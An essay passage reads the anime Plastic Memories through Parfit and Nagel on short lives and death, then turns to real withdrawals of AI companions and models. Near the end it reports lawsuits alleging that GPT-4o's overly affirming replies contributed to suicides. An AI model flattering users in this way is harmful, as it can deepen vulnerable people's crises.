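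This argument is convincing about killing at will, but if the limit is real, SAI cannot choose to let a Giftia reach its tenth birthday. Osmond similarly distinguishes the Giftias from the cloned organ donors in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, whom other people kill for their own benefit. The example applies to SAI if the limit is a setting that the company could change. It also applies to any good days that the staff take from a Giftia by coming early, as when Andie collects Derek a week before his date. Only the danger of a collapse can justify taking that week from him, because creating Derek did not entitle SAI to end his life.

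The limit itself is closer to the case of a couple who know that any child they have will be healthy and happy until the age of nine and then die of an incurable inherited disease. If they have the child anyway, they kill nobody, but many people would still think they had done something wrong, even though it is hard to say to whom. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. The child cannot say that his parents made him worse off, because his life was worth living and he would otherwise never have existed.

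Parfit thought the couple could still be making a mistake if they had a better option. He argued that when the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. A couple who could wait a year and have a healthy child instead should therefore wait. For SAI, this is a reason to stop selling Giftias until it can make them last, if a solution is in sight and the company would eventually make just as many. If no solution is in sight, stopping would mean no Giftias at all, and Parfit's principle does not apply.

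Being owned may be worse for a Giftia than having a short life. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that people who create such a being must give it a fair chance of a satisfactory existence and choose features that will not doom it to pointless misery. Nine good years probably meet that standard, but owning the Giftia does not. They think that giving such a being a lower moral status because it is legally property is about as odious as it was in human slavery. This objection would still apply if a Giftia lived to eighty, and the wrong would last much longer.

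They place similar obligations on anyone who buys and activates such a being or takes it over from someone else. SAI and its customers therefore share the responsibility. Each time Mirabel's owner orders a replacement, she brings another person into existence who will last nine years, even if that person looks like the last one. SAI did the same when it created Andie in a reused body to save the price of a new one. Andie's own lifespan began then, and a marksman will eventually have to retrieve her too.

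## Isla and Tsukasa: attachment when the last day is known

Isla is a marksman who is close to her own retrieval. In episode 2 she has at most 2,000 hours left, about 2.4 per cent of her lifespan, or the equivalent of roughly two years in an eighty-year human life. Kazuki and Hanada know the figure, but nobody tells Tsukasa.

By then Isla has spent almost a third of her life keeping people at a distance. She blamed herself for not being there when Michiru's father maimed Kazuki three years earlier. Kazuki ended their partnership, and Isla withdrew into serving tea. At home in the dormitory she ignores Tsukasa. In episode 3 he takes her to an amusement park so they will have some memories of working together, but she tells him she wasn't built to play in such places and runs off. But she keeps the key ring he buys her there, although she normally refuses presents.

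Tsukasa learns in episode 6 that Isla has 1,000 hours left, and decides to remain her partner. On their second visit to the park, he finds out that she has a favourite bench where she likes to watch other people enjoy themselves, and that she has never tried a ride. They go on the rides together, and he promises to stay with her until the end. At the carnival in episode 8, she asks whether being near her hurts him. When he admits that it does and says he stays because he loves her, she shouts that she can't accept it.

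Isla and Tsukasa become a couple in episode 10, with less than a month left before her retrieval. Hayashi fills the time with small things. They cook rice omelettes that turn out badly, Isla lets Tsukasa read her diary, and they go to work on a day off. One night she breaks down in tears and climbs into his bed for comfort.

On the last day, as Ekens describes it, Isla talks about retrieving her best friend, Chelsea. She asks Tsukasa to carry out her own retrieval on the Ferris wheel, where she was happiest. When the park closes he can't move, and she has to coax him on. They take turns listing what they love about each other, and he includes her clumsiness and height. She tells him he may love somebody else one day. Then she gives him the ring, and he kisses her as her time runs out.

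### Whether the grief is worth it

Isla thinks anyone who gets close to her will suffer. When she realizes in episode 9 that she loves Tsukasa, she takes this as another reason to avoid him. Michiru, who lost her Giftia father, is angry with Tsukasa. She asks why he confessed when he knew how little time Isla had, and accuses him of refusing to see how much pain it will cause. He replies that he wants to make memories for both of them.

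That reply has an obvious problem, because the retrieval will erase Isla's memories. Only Tsukasa will keep any, so Isla can benefit from their time together only while it is happening. But Tsukasa will also bear most of the grief. He knows the date and has accepted what comes after it, and Isla is trying to protect him from something he has chosen.

Michiru is more convincing about what the confession does to Isla. Isla had been coping by wanting very little. The confession leaves her to choose between hurting Tsukasa now and hurting him in a month. She spends a few of her remaining days in Eru's room, feeling guilty and trying to work out what she feels.

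Kazuki sides with Isla at first. She splits up Isla and Tsukasa's partnership, citing the office's ban on romances, but later admits to Tsukasa that she wanted to spare them both. When he refuses to give Isla up, Kazuki changes her mind. She takes Isla on a job she has picked to help persuade her, in which a mafia boss wants a friend for Sarah, his Giftia bodyguard, before her retrieval. Afterwards Kazuki tells Isla that tearing herself away will leave Tsukasa with only painful memories. Kazuki speaks from some experience, because Isla spent three years making tea after Kazuki broke with her.

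Her argument works because Tsukasa is already in love. He will grieve whatever Isla does, so avoiding him would only deprive them both of the good weeks beforehand. It doesn't follow that someone who is still unattached ought to fall in love with a Giftia who has a month left. A commenter on Random Curiosity's review of the finale, *I Hope One Day, You'll Be Reunited*, pointed out that people keep dogs even though dogs live only about as long as a Giftia, but added that some people never get over a loss. That seems right, so whether to become attached depends on the person. Tsukasa is back at work within nine months, but Hayashi wrote him to recover, so his case doesn't show how a real person would cope.

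Knowing the date also gives Isla time to prepare. When Kazuki hands Tsukasa the retrieval form and tells him to sign it, Isla overhears and starts teaching Tsukasa how to grow her herbs and make tea. By the time he shows her the form, she has had some time to think, and she approves. A being made to please may still agree too easily, but nobody in the series understands retrieval better than Isla. She has carried it out for years, including on her best friend, and she has seen from Marcia what happens without it.

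### What Isla loses

Isla lives out a Giftia's full lifespan. If the official synopsis is right that SAI can't extend that lifespan, it isn't obvious that her death deprives her of anything.

The philosopher Nagel (1970) argued in *Death* that death can be bad only because of what it takes away. Being dead is not unpleasant, and Shakespeare is no worse off than Proust for having been dead longer. Merely keeping a body alive isn't worth much either. Nagel thought almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying twenty years later without waking. If death is a misfortune, it happens to the person who was alive, with her particular history and possibilities.

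On this account, the time Isla's body might spend as a Wanderer is worth no more to her than the coma. Retrieval deprives her only of time in which she would still have been herself. Tsukasa waits until the end, so he takes minutes from her at most, whereas Andie took about a week from Derek. The 81,920-hour limit causes the rest of Isla's loss.

Nagel found it harder to say whether a limit that applies to everybody can be a misfortune, and he called this the most serious difficulty for the view that death is always an evil. Most people think it tragic that Keats died at 25 but not that Tolstoy died at 82. Perhaps they regard a loss as tragic only if it was not inevitable. Blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, because it is normal for moles. By this reasoning Isla's death is not tragic either, since no Giftia gets more time than she does.

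Nagel leaned the other way. He accepted that human beings, observed from outside, have a natural lifespan, but argued that people don't experience their own lives as having such a limit. They see an open-ended future with more of the things that have made life good so far, and death cancels it. In an expanded version of the essay, Nagel added that people already know the goods they will lose, whereas a mole has never known sight. He also denied that death is less bad because it is inevitable. Six months of agony before death would be just as unpleasant if everyone were certain to go through it. If people normally lived for a thousand years, dying at 80 would be a tragedy, and he suggested that it may already be a very widespread one.

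Part of this fits Isla badly. Her future ends at a known hour, and she may have fitted her hopes to the nine years she has always expected. In her diary, after the omelettes, she hopes for another wonderful day with Tsukasa, and she gets several. But one more after the last would also have been good, and she knows what it would have been like. She is even less like the mole than a human being is, because she lives among people who can expect decades more and is in love with one of them. The limit therefore deprives her of something, although its remaining in place doesn't wrong her if it couldn't have been removed.

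Nagel's account also implies, awkwardly for Tsukasa, that the happier he makes Isla, the more she has to lose. She had rather little while she was serving tea and avoiding everyone, and if she had kept away from him she would have lost less by dying, but only because her life would have been worse. Anyone who consistently tried to lose less by dying would aim for a life that was not worth continuing.

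In a footnote to the expanded version, Nagel later concluded that deprivation fails to capture something about the prospect of permanent nothingness. Isla's night of crying may have more to do with that prospect than with any particular day she will miss.

### The critics and *Blade Runner*

UK Anime Network's reviewer thought the first episode was terrific but that the series then wasted its premise. The reviewer felt that Hayashi raised hard questions about death and loss, then spent most of his time on a predictable romantic comedy about an unconvincing couple. Ekens was kinder, giving the finale an A- and praising the series for encouraging emotional honesty in both carers and patients, and for not making Isla's death entirely about Tsukasa's feelings. But she counted only about six good episodes, all of them romance, plus three episodes' worth of "half-baked science fiction" and a lot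 of comedy she could have done without.

The reviewer at Random Curiosity had also expected science fiction, and decided the mistake was his own. To him, the Giftias were a device for creating a class of short-lived people and a department to see them off. The finale reminded him of a girl with leukaemia, his best friend during a childhood hospital stay, whom he never saw again. One of his readers replied that the story would hardly change if Isla had cancer instead.

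Much of the romance would be the same if Isla were a human cancer patient. But a cancer patient would not know the hour of her death, she would probably be too ill for a day of fairground rides, and her boyfriend would not have to sign a form and then end her life himself. UK Anime Network's complaint is harder to answer, because Tsukasa works for the company that made Isla and the love story leaves little room for asking what else the company might do for her. A reader at Random Curiosity found Tsukasa strangely resigned and wanted a scene in which he tries frantically to save her and fails.

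Isla is resigned too. Osmond contrasted the Giftias with the Replicants in Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner*, androids with similarly short lives who fight savagely to live longer. The Giftias he had seen grieved at parting from their families but showed no anger. He wrote this no later than 21 April 2015, before episode 4, and called the series entirely non-violent so far. Marcia's attack soon made that description out of date, but the contrast still holds because a Wanderer isn't demanding a longer life. Nearly all the resistance to retrieval comes from humans, such as Chizu at her door, Michiru running away with her father, and the owner who hides Derek.

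Osmond wondered how much of this acceptance was Japanese, and mentioned *mono no aware*, an aesthetic that finds wistful beauty in things that do not last. SAI may also build its Giftias to be accepting. The Replicants also have someone to blame, because their maker deliberately gave them four-year lifespans as a safeguard, whereas the Giftias would gain nothing from a revolt if their limit is a technical fault.

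### When companies withdraw real machines

People also grieve for real machines. In August 2025, OpenAI abruptly replaced GPT-4o, a chatbot model that many users found warm, with GPT-5. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) analysed 150 public posts in Japanese and English from 8 and 9 August, over 90 per cent of them from X. Naito and a version of GPT-5 classified the posts independently, and Naito settled the 27 disagreements. Posts counted as attachment if they treated GPT-4o as something like a friend or partner. 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78.4 per cent) and 29 of the 76 English posts (38.2 per cent) did so, an odds ratio of 5.9.

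Naito attributes the gap to a more interdependent sense of self in East Asia, but the study did not test this, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found attachment in about 27 per cent of 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts. Both samples consist of people who cared enough to post. Like the funerals owners hold for AIBO, Sony's robot dog, their grief is evidence of attachment, but not evidence that retiring GPT-4o could harm the model.

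Few users get as much notice as Isla and Tsukasa. Sony closed its AIBO division in 2006 and ended support in 2014. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of the protests, but later gave fifteen days' notice before retiring it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). In China, the two largest AI platforms shut down customized companions on 15 July 2026 with ten days' notice, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. A 19-year-old quoted in The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026) compared it to "being told the date of my lover's death".

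Owners of AIBO robot dogs can have a better farewell than some users of AI companions. *AIBOにみる「修理の心得」* (Norimatsu and Mōri, 2025) explains that former Sony engineers repair the dogs, and that owners can donate one that is past repair for parts, after a funeral meant to return its soul to its owner. In *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026), a Chinese user says she never got to say goodbye to her AI boyfriend of two years. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports more closure among people who ended such relationships themselves. It proposes a companion with a built-in life cycle that the user knows about from the start, which is close to a Giftia.

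None of these withdrawals erases as much as a retrieval does. ChatGPT users kept their GPT-4o conversations, and developers could still use the model at the time. According to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*, ByteDance's Doubao chatbot left old chats readable until 15 October, while Alibaba's Qwen cut off access at shutdown. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of its released models, the numbers needed to run them again, for as long as the company exists.

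Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them, which SAI's rules do not require for Giftias. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, expressed an interest in continuing to write, and the company gave it a newsletter (Anthropic, *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). Anthropic is unsure whether its models have any moral status, warns that context can bias their answers, and does not promise to act on every preference.

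An old AIBO is no danger to anyone, but GPT-4o was allegedly dangerous because of the attachment itself. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an incident database entry, mentions eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. Marcia became dangerous only after she had forgotten Souta, whereas GPT-4o, if the lawsuits are right, was dangerous while it was working normally and its users felt close to it.
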